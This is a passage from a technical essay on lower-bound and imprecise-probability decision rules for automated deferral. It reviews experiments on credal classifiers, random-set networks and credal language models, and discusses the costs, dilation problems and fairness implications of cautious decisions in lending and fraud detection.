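She should also record the type of each mistake. In the full example, 20 mistakes in 100 suspensions give an average impact of 8.4 if the accounts were all hijacked and 4.0 if they were all legitimate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the lowest confidence in the software that results from any prior distribution consistent with the assessor's stated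 beliefs. Even with this precaution, they found that such logs could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

A confidence bound applies to the average over all accepted cases, so it cannot show which account is risky. The system still needs a score to select cases, and a belief function can provide it. The designer can then use the confidence bound to check whether the selection works.

### Why intervals are hard to score

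A score that rewards honest intervals would be convenient for training and comparing classifiers. For single probabilities, the Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1) rewards honest reports. It is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster who thinks the probability of fraud is 0.6 expects the smallest penalty only if she reports 0.6.

Intervals are harder to score because a single outcome cannot contradict a forecast of 0.6 to 0.9. Even with many outcomes, an interval from 0 to 1 is never wrong. A score therefore has to reward narrow intervals as well as correct ones, and the data do not determine how much to reward narrowness.

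Incentives are also a problem. Suppose Ann is sure that the probability of fraud is 0.6, while Ben knows only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and wants to minimise his worst expected penalty. If Ben reports 0.6, his penalty is 0.16 if the account is fraudulent and 0.36 if it is not. His worst expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the same as Ann's expected penalty.

We could add a special score for anyone who reports the interval. If this score brings Ben's worst expected penalty below 0.24, the expected penalty at a probability of exactly 0.6 is also below 0.24, so Ann would do better to report the interval too. If his worst expected penalty is above 0.24, Ben would do better to report 0.6. If it is exactly 0.24, he has no reason to prefer the honest report.

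Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no single real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. Anyone comparing two classifiers that output intervals therefore has to either use more than one measure, such as how often strong beliefs are false and how wide the intervals are, or choose a particular decision and measure its results.

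## Do lower-bound rules make fewer errors in experiments?

A system that declines more cases usually makes fewer errors on the ones it decides, whatever rule it follows. An experiment therefore has to compare a lower-bound rule with a simpler rule that decides the same number of cases, or assign a value to the cases each rule leaves undecided.

### Scoring a system that may decline

Suppose one classifier labels all 1,000 accounts in a test and gets 900 right, while a cautious one labels only 500 and gets 475 right. The cautious classifier is more accurate, at 95% compared with 90%, but it may have skipped the hard accounts. If the other classifier had labelled only the 500 accounts it was most confident about, it might have got 485 right, or 97%. Researchers therefore report accuracy together with coverage, the share of cases labelled, or fix coverage at a level such as 80% and let each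 method select which cases to label.

Accuracy means little when coverage is very low. In one of the language-model tests below, a system answered only three of 250 questions and got all three right. Its accuracy was 100%, but the exact 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy is 37%.

The simplest score for a classifier that can name several classes at once is discounted accuracy, which gives an answer of k classes a score of 1/k if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a bet. A bookmaker pays 1 for the right class and accepts bets only on single classes. A classifier that has narrowed the answer down to k classes can pick one of them with equal probability. If the true class is among them, it wins with probability 1/k, whichever class that is. Any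 other way of choosing guarantees less, because it gives at least one of the classes a chance below 1/k.

Zaffalon and colleagues imagine one physician who always lists every possible disease and another who names a disease at random. Discounted accuracy gives both the same average score, although the first is at least honest about knowing so little. The list always gets the same small score, while the guess gets either 1 or 0, so someone who dislikes risk will prefer the list. How much higher the list should score is a matter of preference. For two classes, Zaffalon and colleagues think an answer that names both should score between 0.6 and 0.8, and they use 0.65.

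This value sets the decision threshold. The expected score for naming a single class is the probability that the class is right, so naming one class beats naming both only if that probability is above 0.65. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.35 for declining to choose. The 0.65 threshold is close to the 0.667 that the system needed to suspend an account when only fraud justified it.

The value given to naming both classes can also decide which classifier scores higher. Zaffalon and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple classifier that always names one class, with a credal version that names both classes when its evidence is too weak to separate them. On a set of chess positions, the credal version named a single class for 2% of cases after 5 training examples and for 85% after 150. On the cases it left undecided, naive Bayes was right 59% to 65% of the time, depending on the size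 of the training set. The credal classifier therefore scored slightly higher when naming both classes was worth 0.65, but naive Bayes scored slightly higher when it was worth 0.6.

They also generated artificial data and trained both classifiers 4,000 times at each of three sample sizes. With 25 examples, the credal classifier left 20% of cases undecided, and naive Bayes was right on 64% of those. With 100 examples, these figures fell to 4% and 54%. The credal classifier had become better at finding cases that were nearly 50/50, but it left so few undecided that its advantage was still only about 0.4 percentage points (0.04 × 0.11).

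Risk aversion is also a weaker argument when a system decides many cases, because the wins and losses from guessing average out. Zaffalon and colleagues show that the extra value of listing every class rather than guessing tends to zero as the number of cases grows. A bank that checks thousands of accounts needs another reason to reward undecided answers, such as their usefulness to a reviewer.

### Choosing a set by its lower expected score

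In *Cautious classifier ensembles for set-valued decision-making*, Zhang, Quost and Masson (2025) use a lower bound to choose which set of classes to output. Each decision tree in their cautious random forest produces probability intervals. The forest combines these into a belief function, and the system outputs the set with the highest lower expected score.

An answer scores a fixed amount if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise, so its lower expected score is that amount multiplied by the belief in the set of classes it names. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 if it names one class, 0.65 if it names two and 0.47 if it names three. The table applies these values to the account, first with the original masses and then after the engineer moves 0.2 of mass from fraud to the whole frame.

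| Answer | Value if correct | Original belief | Lower expected score | Belief on weaker evidence | Lower expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| F or C | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| F, C or L | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |

The system first outputs "fraudulent". On the weaker evidence, it outputs all three classes, which amounts to deferring. With the pignistic probability, "fraudulent" would still have the highest expected score on that evidence, at 0.60.

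Zhang and colleagues tested their forests on 15 datasets, looking for a good compromise between accuracy and how often the forest names a single class. The experiment does test decisions based on a lower bound, but what counts as a good compromise depends on the values in the second column.

Ma and Denœux faced the same difficulty when they compared rules that discard dominated classes with rules that assign a value to every set of classes. They used standard datasets and artificial data drawn from normal distributions. They valued each set as a weighted average of its members' values, with weights that depend on the order of those values and reflect the user's attitude to imprecise answers. They call defining this value a critical issue both for making decisions and for evaluating the rules. If a rule chooses using the same values that are used to score it, it has an advantage over rules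 that ignore them.

In an earlier paper, *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021) also added a layer that makes decisions from expected utilities to their prototype-based image network. They tested it on signals and semantic relationships as well as images. They report that the combination improved accuracy and assigned confusing cases to sets of classes. Their general criterion is the Hurwicz mixture, which uses the lower bound alone only at its most pessimistic setting.

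Interval dominance, which keeps every class whose upper bound reaches the highest lower bound, can leave sets that are too large to be useful. In *Interval Criterion-Based Evidential Set-Valued Classification*, Imoussaten and Montmain propose a compromise that compares the pignistic probability of one class with the plausibility of another. On the weaker evidence, fraud has a belief of 0.4, hijacking has a plausibility of 0.5 and legitimacy has a plausibility of 0.4, so interval dominance keeps all three. The pignistic probability of fraud is 0.6, which is above both plausibilities, so the compromise keeps only fraud. They tested their method on pictures of clothing with five measures, and it did well on those that reward a trade-off between caution and precision. It is less cautious than interval dominance by design, because it only keeps classes that interval dominance also keeps.

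### Random-set networks on unfamiliar and altered images

Manchingal and colleagues compared random-set networks, which output beliefs for selected sets of classes, with two Bayesian methods and two ensemble methods. They trained every model from scratch and report that the random-set networks were more accurate on several image collections, including ImageNet. To measure accuracy, they used the class with the highest pignistic probability, a best estimate computed from the beliefs, as the network's prediction. The network never declined to make a prediction, so these results don't test a lower-bound rule.

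They also tested whether uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar images. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits also received pictures of clothing and of Japanese characters. They report that random-set networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the other methods, using either the entropy of the pignistic probability (a measure of how spread out it is) or the width of the credal set. The width did especially well on ImageNet. This separation is useful for deferral, because a digit classifier should always defer when it receives a picture of a shirt, where every answer is wrong. But detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from finding the likely errors among familiar digits.

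One example uses two slightly altered versions of a handwritten 3, designed to mislead a network. A standard network answered "4" both times, with confidences of 97% and 99%. The random-set network gave "3 or 6" a confidence of 48% on one version and wrongly answered "6" with a confidence of 33% on the other. A system that required a confidence above 0.667 would have acted on both of the standard network's wrong answers and deferred both times with the random-set network. This illustrates how caution can help, but one digit is too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

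### Language models that commit when one answer dominates

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) tested this more directly in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They used three fairly small open models from 2024 (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). For each task, they usually trained five adapters per model (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour). The adapters differed in size, learning rate and training sample, so each represents a reasonable way to fit the same data.

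Each answer's bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities that the five adapters assign to it. If interval dominance rules out all but one answer, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns every answer that remains.

The rule has no adjustable threshold, but in practice it behaves much like a fixed threshold of 0.5. An answer with a lower bound above 0.5 always dominates, because the probabilities of the other answers sum to less than 0.5 under every distribution in the credal set. On free-form questions, the rule agreed with an explicit threshold of 0.5 on at least 98.4% of prompts in every test. That threshold is appropriate when an error loses as much as a correct answer gains. In the simplified account example, an error loses twice as much, so the system would need a threshold of 0.667, and interval dominance between the labels would not be cautious enough.

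The multiple-choice tests come closest to a fair comparison. Manchingal and colleagues used 500 questions from OpenBookQA, a school science test, and 500 from ARC-Challenge, a harder science test that they had not used to train the adapters. They also averaged the probabilities of the same five adapters and had this ensemble answer the same number of questions, choosing those with the lowest entropy. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates.

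| Test and model | Share committed | Accuracy, dominance rule | Accuracy, averaged ensemble | Errors, dominance rule | Errors, averaged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, Llama | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 12 | 17 |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 7 | 6 |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 21 | 21 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% | 35 | 41 |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 29 | 32 |
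| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 37 | 41 |

In total, the dominance rule made 141 errors in 2,554 answers, 11% fewer than the averaged ensemble's 158. The difference is only 17 answers, and the three models were tested on the same questions, so the results support a small advantage at most.

### Accuracy at 80% coverage

Manchingal and colleagues also ranked questions by the lower bound and measured accuracy on the top 80%. This tests the ranking rather than the commitment rule. They added free-form questions from CoQA, where each question is about a passage, and from TriviaQA, both with a supporting passage and without one ("closed book").

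In the table, the number before each slash is the accuracy with the lower bound, and the number after it is the accuracy of the averaged ensemble. The ensemble uses the better of two common scores, entropy and mutual information (which measures disagreement between the adapters).

| Accuracy at 80% coverage | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 85.0 / 84.5 | 84.5 / 84.0 | 82.5 / 79.0 |
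| TriviaQA with passage | 91.5 / 92.0 | 92.0 / 94.0 | 86.0 / 90.5 |
| TriviaQA closed book | 84.5 / 83.5 | 86.5 / 85.0 | 62.0 / 66.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 99.8 / 99.5 | 98.0 / 96.8 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.3 / 95.0 | 89.0 / 85.3 | 93.8 / 94.0 |

The lower bound was ahead in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.1 percentage points. Choosing the better of the two scores after seeing the results slightly favours the averaged ensemble. Against entropy alone, the lower bound led by an average of 0.7 points.

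The advantage over a single model was much larger, but most of it may come from the extra training. On TriviaQA with the passage, ranking by the original Gemma model's entropy gave 71.0%, while ranking by the lower bound gave 91.5%. But the original model had no adapter, and Gemma reached 90.0% with a single adapter and a standard Bayesian approximation to its uncertainty.

The researchers used each baseline's own probabilities without recalibrating them. This matters little when coverage is fixed, because recalibration usually leaves the order of the cases nearly unchanged. It would matter more in a test where each method had to set its own threshold.

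### Were the lower bounds too high?

On the multiple-choice tests, Manchingal and colleagues grouped questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval and compared each group's accuracy with its average bounds. Accuracy lay between the bounds for 24 of 30 groups. In the other six, it was below the lower bound, which is dangerous because a rule that relies on that bound could act when it shouldn't.

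Most of these misses were among the most confident answers. For example, the top group for Qwen on ARC-Challenge contained 81% of the questions and had an average lower bound of 0.96, which implies an error rate of at most 4%, but about 6% of its answers were wrong. The average width across all groups was between 0.40 and 0.48, so many of the other intervals were wide enough to contain the accuracy easily. The five adapters also share one base model, so they can all inherit the same error.

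### Free-form answers

The first word of a free-form answer can vary even when the meaning doesn't. In one example, a passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question is what they make for the event. The five adapters gave the first word "special" probabilities between 0.029 and 0.938, because some gave a higher probability to the capitalized "Special". Four different first words remained undominated, so the system could not choose one.

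A second version of the rule therefore compares meanings. The system lists likely answers, uses each adapter to group those that mean the same, and adds up the probabilities in each group. In the Diwali example, the adapters gave the shared meaning a total of at least 0.776, and the system correctly committed to it. Because the system can't list every possible answer, it adds the leftover probability to the upper bound of every meaning. Without this cautious step, Llama would have committed on 66.0% of CoQA questions instead of 40.4%, and its accuracy on the questions where it committed would have dropped from 95% to 90%.

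| Free-form test | Share committed | Accuracy when committed | Accuracy of the best answer on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31% to 48% | 91% to 96% | 74% to 78% |
| TriviaQA closed book | 24% to 46% | 95% to 96% | 56% to 77% |
| TriviaQA with passage | 1% to 6% | 94% to 100% | 76% to 86% |

The high accuracy in the third column comes with low coverage. On CoQA, the averaged ensemble was about as accurate as the rule when it answered the same number of questions. The 100% results on TriviaQA with the passage come from Llama and Gemma, which each answered only three of 250 questions. Their adapters formatted answers differently, so the search left most of the probability unexplored. The system therefore deferred largely because of formatting, even though its best answers were usually right.

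The rule helped more in detecting bad evidence. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the CoQA passage with an unsuitable one, the share of questions the system answered fell to between 4% and 8%, and only 22% to 33% of those answers were correct. They then set an entropy threshold for the averaged ensemble so that it answered as many normal questions as the dominance rule. With unsuitable passages, the ensemble answered more questions than the rule for Gemma (more than twice as many) and Llama, but not for Qwen.

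Agreement between adapters also doesn't show whether a request is safe. Gemma committed to an answer on 97% of harmful prompts and 38% of ordinary ones, because safety training had taught all the adapters to refuse harmful requests. Its answers to the harmful prompts were refusals, so it was right to commit to them.

### Acting on a stated penalty

One experiment uses the lower-bound rule itself. A correct answer scores 1, an error scores −κ and declining scores 0. The system answers only when the lower bound on its expected score is above zero, which means the lower bound on the probability of a correct answer must be above κ/(1 + κ).

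Manchingal and colleagues report coverage and accuracy for several penalties. They don't compare the rule with a baseline, but their other results allow a rough comparison. On the same 250 CoQA questions, Llama's averaged ensemble had an accuracy of 84.0% on the 80% it was least uncertain about. The last two columns give the average score per question, counting declined questions as zero.

| Penalty κ | Required lower bound | Share answered | Accuracy | Lower-bound rule | Averaged ensemble at 80% |
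|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 54% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 95% | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 28% | 97% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 16% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The lower-bound rule was more accurate at every penalty but never scored higher, because it declined too many questions that it would have answered correctly. When the penalty rises from 1 to 2, for example, the system stops answering questions with a lower bound between 0.5 and 0.667. About 90% of its answers to those questions were right, far more than the required 66.7%.

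Gemma shows the same pattern on CoQA. Qwen's averaged ensemble was less accurate, and with Qwen the lower-bound rule scored higher at penalties of 2 and 4. This comparison is rough because the 80% coverage was not chosen to suit any of the penalties. Even so, the lower bound was slightly too high on confident multiple-choice answers and much too low on many free-form ones.

### More members, wider intervals

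Adding an ensemble member can't narrow the intervals, because it can't raise a minimum or lower a maximum. An answer survives if its upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound. An answer that survives with five adapters therefore still survives when a sixth is added, so the set of surviving answers can't shrink.

If five networks give fraud a probability of 0.8, adding a sixth that gives it 0.2 lowers the average to 0.7 and the lower bound to 0.2. One badly trained network can therefore stop a system that relies on the lower bound from acting.

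When Manchingal and colleagues increased the number of Llama adapters from two to five, the share of CoQA questions on which the system committed to a first word fell from 38.6% to 26.6%. When the rule compares meanings, the share can also rise, because a new adapter changes which answers the search finds and how the system groups them. For Gemma, it rose from 44.8% with two adapters to 53.8% with three, and was 48.8% with five. Adding ensemble members may thus make a system more cautious without any change in the evidence, so comparisons between interval-based systems should keep the number of members fixed.

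### Does the width track missing evidence?

With real data, nobody can observe how a prediction would have changed if the training data had been different. Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data*, therefore simulated mineral deposits with known probabilities. They retrained the model 80 times, each time drawing new random results at the same drilling locations, and measured how much its predictions varied at 784 points. They then checked how well the width of the interval and the mutual information of the averaged ensemble, both computed from a single small ensemble, ranked those points by this variation.

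With two classes and two to five ensemble members, the width's rank correlation with the simulated truth was 0.06 to 0.07 higher than the averaged ensemble's, and with five members it was about 0.52. The two measures were statistically indistinguishable with 10 and 20 members, and the averaged ensemble was ahead by 0.03 with 40. Jeevankumar and colleagues suggest that extreme members dominate the range in a large ensemble, but they did not test this. On real rock samples from South Australia, the width again led by 0.01 to 0.03 with up to five members and trailed with ten or more.

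When the researchers cut the training data from 500 samples to 100, the advantage of using intervals fluctuated between 0.04 and 0.07 with no trend. It should have grown if intervals are most useful when evidence is scarce. The width of the intervals seems to compensate for having few ensemble members rather than few training samples.

Both measures also miss errors that all members share, such as when every member extends an ore body into barren granite that no survey has sampled. The study ranked locations by uncertainty and did not test whether a lower-bound rule would choose better places to drill.

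### Missing tests

A language model can also state an interval in words, which requires no adapters. Manchingal and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Anita Yang and others prompt models for lower and upper probabilities, or build intervals from several stated predictions. Apparently, no one has published a test of whether a system makes fewer errors when it acts only on the stated lower number. Shen's results give a reason to doubt that it would, since small models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100% whether they were right or wrong. Asking such a model several times might just produce a narrow interval near the top of the scale.

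There also seems to be no experiment that compares a lower-bound rule with a well-calibrated probability, using thresholds chosen for the same loss function, and then measures what happens to the deferred cases. In the experiments on the naive credal classifier, the cautious forests and the credal language models, bounds do determine the answer, but answers are scored against known labels and an undecided answer gets either a value fixed in advance or no value. A real reviewer might make mistakes, take days to respond or find evidence that the classifier never had.

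A bank could run the missing test on its own accounts. It would train one ensemble, calibrate the average on past cases, and choose the thresholds for the average and the lower bound that give the highest average impact on those cases. It would then apply both rules, unchanged, to later accounts, including customers of a newly launched product, and record wrong suspensions, losses from delayed suspensions, and reviewers' errors. If the lower-bound rule did better only for the new product, the bank would know that the rule's advantage came from handling unfamiliar cases. If the rule also did better on ordinary accounts, the bank should check whether it had calibrated the average properly.

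## What does the caution cost, and is it rational to pay it?

When a system defers, it may lose the benefit of acting, a reviewer has to spend time on the case, and harm can continue while the case waits. In principle, the impact values already include these losses, because they compare acting with the fallback, but a designer can easily leave one out. On the slightly weaker evidence about the account, the expected impact of suspending it was between −0.6 and 7.0, so the system deferred. If a review takes staff time worth 1 unit and the designer forgot to count it, the correct bounds are 0.4 and 8.0, and the system should have suspended the account.

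Deferring can also make later deferrals more harmful. Earlier, waiting had a value of −4 for a fraudulent account, −12 for a hijacked one and 0 for a legitimate one. Suppose those values are for a one-day wait. If a team can review 200 accounts a day and the system defers on 220, the backlog reaches 400 accounts after 20 days, and a new case waits three days. If the harm grows in proportion to the wait, the impacts of suspending become 18, 26 and −20, and the lower bound for the same account rises from −0.6 to 6.6. A system with fixed impact values would keep adding to the queue, so the values should depend on the queue's length.

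### The Ambiguity Dilemma

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) measured the cost of caution by having simulated agents bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, an agent sees four tosses and can then bet on the fifth. Betting on heads is like buying a ticket, at a random price between 0 and 1, that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. Betting on tails is like selling that ticket, and abstaining pays 0. The agents remember all earlier tosses. The researchers ran 1,000 tests of 1,000 games for each of five biases, and all agents faced the same tosses and prices.

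The benchmark agent, Stan, is an ordinary Bayesian that initially treats every bias of the coin as equally likely. After h heads in T tosses, its probability of heads is (h + 1)/(T + 2). The imprecise Bayesian agents use a credal set, in which the probability of heads runs from (h + 1)/(T + 100) to (h + 99)/(T + 100). A third group of agents starts with a mass of 0.01 on heads, 0.01 on tails and 0.98 on the whole frame {heads, tails}, and learns by Dempster's rule. The researchers paired both kinds of cautious agent with seven decision rules.

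Maximin, one of these rules, is the same here as the lower-bound rule with a threshold of zero, because abstaining has a fixed value. The agent buys the ticket if the price is below its lowest probability of heads, sells it if the price is above its highest, and otherwise abstains. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the imprecise agent's interval still runs from 0.2 to 0.984, so it abstains at a price of 0.55. Stan, whose probability of heads is 0.93, buys at that price.

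Maximin had the lowest profits of all the rules. The imprecise maximin agent abstained in about 77 of the 1,000 games, whatever the bias. If all prices are equally likely, its chance of abstaining equals the width of its interval, 98/(T + 100), so it should abstain about 13 times in the first 20 games and about 13 in the last 500. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, an agent who knew the bias could expect to win 410 units, and abstaining would lose the imprecise agent about 8 of them. The total loss is therefore small, but most of it comes early, when the agent has little data.

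Abstaining didn't protect the agents from losses either. The researchers counted how often each agent's running total was negative, and Stan did best on this measure too. Maximin did worse than most of the other rules. Even good bets sometimes lose, so an agent needs earlier winnings to cover its losses, and an agent that abstains builds up winnings more slowly.

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) had already described this trade-off in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*. A more divergent credal set represents ignorance better, but it makes learning slower and so leads to worse decisions in the short run. Dempster's rule hardly helped. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, it gave an interval from 0.206 to 0.976, and the maximin agent that used it abstained in about 76 games instead of 77. A near tie was almost inevitable because the Dempster-Shafer agents turned the tosses into masses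 with the same formula as the imprecise agents' bounds, then combined them with almost uninformative initial masses. The result is therefore weak evidence about other ways of using belief functions.

How much the agents lose by being cautious also depends on how much weight they give to their starting assumptions. Every distribution in their credal sets gives those assumptions as much weight as 100 tosses. In Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, they get the weight of only two tosses. A maximin agent using that model would start in complete ignorance, with an even wider interval, from 0 to 1, but it would learn so quickly that, by the same calculation, it would abstain in only about 3 games out of 1,000.

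*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stan has done at least as well as every other agent tested so far. But the coin's bias never changes during a test, so past tosses are always a good guide to later ones. A bank can't assume that past cases are a good guide to new kinds of fraud. Ordinary Bayesians with badly chosen starting assumptions can also do much worse than Stan. Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that Stan would do badly if it also had to guess the overall frequency of heads, because it would strongly expect about half. This seems mistaken, because an agent that treats every bias as equally likely also treats every total from 0 to 5,000 heads as equally likely.

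### When the bounds are too wide to settle anything

Very wide bounds may give no guidance, because maximality rules out an option only if another is better under every distribution. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies this rule to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The indirect effects of our actions matter a great deal but are very hard to predict. If the credal set reflects this, then perhaps neither of two good causes is better than the other under every distribution, and maximality permits supporting either. Mogensen argues that this conflicts with many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed.

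The lower-bound rule has the opposite problem, because it permits only the fallback when the evidence is unclear. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone who thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) is between 0.45 and 0.65. Suppose the pause is worth 1 if it reduces the risk and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected impact is then between −0.1 and 0.3, so maximality permits both pausing and not pausing, while the lower-bound rule permits only the fallback. Raising the upper probability from 0.65 to 0.95 would change neither result, although the case for a pause would look much better.

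A critic in *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* says that a forecaster who gives a range of 10% to 40% should either combine the analysis into one probability or explain when each end applies. A reply there is that this objection applies to imprecise probabilities themselves, not to maximality. Anthony DiGiovanni defends such probabilities in *Should you go with your best guess?* as a way to suspend judgment. Suspending judgment is different from believing that two options are equally good, since a small improvement to one of two equally good options would make it the better choice.

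An automated system has to act even when a person could suspend judgment, so how it breaks ties can matter a great deal. In the betting experiment, agents that followed interval dominance and picked at random among the remaining options had net losses far more often than any others. Their profits were much higher when they picked the option with the highest upper bound.

The lower-bound rule breaks the tie in favour of the fallback, like the investor who keeps whichever stock she already holds. On the slightly weaker evidence, a bank would leave the account open if that is its default, but keep it frozen if it automatically freezes all flagged accounts.

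Favouring the fallback is reasonable if there is an independent reason to prefer it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) says that in criminal justice the unaided human decision is the constitutional and procedural baseline, and that any use of an algorithm needs to be justified against it. But if the fallback is whatever the software did before, the objection to favouring it is strong, because the rule protects an option that nobody chose on its merits.

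### When more evidence leads to less action

A free and accurate check can stop a cautious system from acting, whatever the result. Suppose suspending an account is worth 10 units if it is fraudulent or hijacked and −20 if it is legitimate. The bank knows from long experience that the probabilities are 0.35 for fraudulent, 0.35 for hijacked and 0.3 for legitimate. The expected impact of suspending is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the system suspends the account.

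An outside service now offers to report either "not fraudulent" or "not hijacked", and its reports are always true. If the account is legitimate, both statements are true, and nobody knows how the service chooses between them. Let x be the probability that the account is legitimate and the service reports "not hijacked". After that report, the probability that the account is legitimate is

$$\frac{x}{0.35+x},$$

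which can be anything from 0 to 0.46, because x can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The expected impact of suspending is then between −3.8 and 10, so the system defers. The bounds are the same after "not fraudulent", so the system defers then too.

Statisticians call this dilation. Dempster's rule keeps the interval from widening here, but its answer is harder to defend. It gives "legitimate" a single probability, 0.3/0.65 ≈ 0.46, after either report. That can't be right for both reports, because the average probability after the check has to equal the 0.3 from before it. The expected impact is −3.8 in both cases, so the system still defers.

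One defence of dilation is that it reflects real uncertainty about the report. If the service reports "not hijacked" for every legitimate account, then suspending accounts after that report loses 3.8 units on average. But the bank could choose a plan before the check. Suspending the account whatever the report has an expected impact of exactly 1 under every distribution. Suspending it only after "not hijacked" has an expected impact between −2.5 and 3.5. The first plan has the highest lower bound, but a system that recalculates its bounds after the report will abandon it.

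The conflict also arises when decisions aim to limit the worst expected regret, which is the shortfall compared with the best option. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) studies such decisions, and the best plan before seeing the data generally differs from the best choice afterwards. A software designer can avoid the conflict by fixing the plan in advance, which is easier for a program than for a person, but she has to foresee the possible reports.

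A system that decides one case at a time can also miss a sure gain. Suppose one contract pays 15 units if an account is fraudulent and loses 10 if it isn't, and a second contract does the reverse. With no evidence about the account, each contract has an expected impact between −10 and 15, so the system declines both, even though together they would gain 5 units for certain. Evaluating both contracts as one action solves the problem if the system can accept them together. If they come one after the other, a system that accepted the first as part of a plan would still decline the second, because the impact of adding it has a lower bound of −10.

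Philosophers disagree about whether a better rule could solve such problems. As Lennertz recounts in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no plausible decision rule works with imprecise probabilities. Sarah Moss replied that people should identify with one precise probability when they have to decide. Bradley examined decision rules by Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, and found that aversion to ambiguity is hard to justify over a series of decisions under any of the three. He concluded that an adequate rule has yet to be found. An ordinary Bayesian who updates consistently avoids such sure losses, although Peden and colleagues note that there are other ways to avoid them.

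### Who has to wait

Caution can also harm some groups more than others. Suppose a lender gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so its system approves a loan only if the belief in repayment is above 0.8. In one group, 850 of 1,000 similar past applicants repaid. With the imprecise Dirichlet model and s = 2, the belief is 850/1,002, or about 0.85, and the system approves the loan. In a smaller group, 17 of 20 repaid. The repayment rate is 85% in both groups, but the belief for the smaller one is 17/22, or about 0.77, so the system defers. At this repayment rate, a group needs more than 32 past cases before the system approves anyone in it.

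If reviewers then reject most of these applicants, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid, and the interval stays wide. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a classifier decline uncertain cases generally raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups, which average results can hide. Declining uncertain cases can still work well if the classifier starts out equally accurate for all groups.

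Deferring a decision can help or harm the person it affects, depending partly on what the system would otherwise have done. A legitimate customer benefits if the system defers instead of suspending her account, but a creditworthy applicant may be worse off if it defers instead of approving her loan, especially if she needs the money soon or the reviewer makes mistakes.

The lender's interests can also differ from the applicant's. Suppose the system defers on 100 applicants, of whom 85 would repay, and reviewers judge 80% of each group correctly. They approve 68 good applicants and 3 bad ones, for a gain of 68 − 12 = 56 units. Approving everyone would have gained 85 − 60 = 25. Deferring leaves the lender better off if the reviews cost less than 31 units in total, but 17 creditworthy applicants don't get a loan.

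Real reviewers may do worse. Sargeant and colleagues cite Angelova and others, who found that most lenders' overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. A few decision makers do outperform the model, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

Sargeant and colleagues analyse two designs under UK law. In selective abstention, the decision-maker doesn't see the model's prediction if it is too uncertain. In selective friction, the decision-maker sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of a single probability, which is highest when the probability is 0.5, but a rule based on wide intervals could raise similar legal questions.

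They think neither design is likely to count as direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, because uncertainty isn't tied closely enough to a characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination is more likely. A neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They argue that being sent more often to manual review, which is slower and less consistent, is such a disadvantage. A lender would then have to show why it couldn't use a less discriminatory alternative, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups or using selective friction. If the lender's intervals are wide because it has little data on a group, a court might also ask why it didn't collect more.

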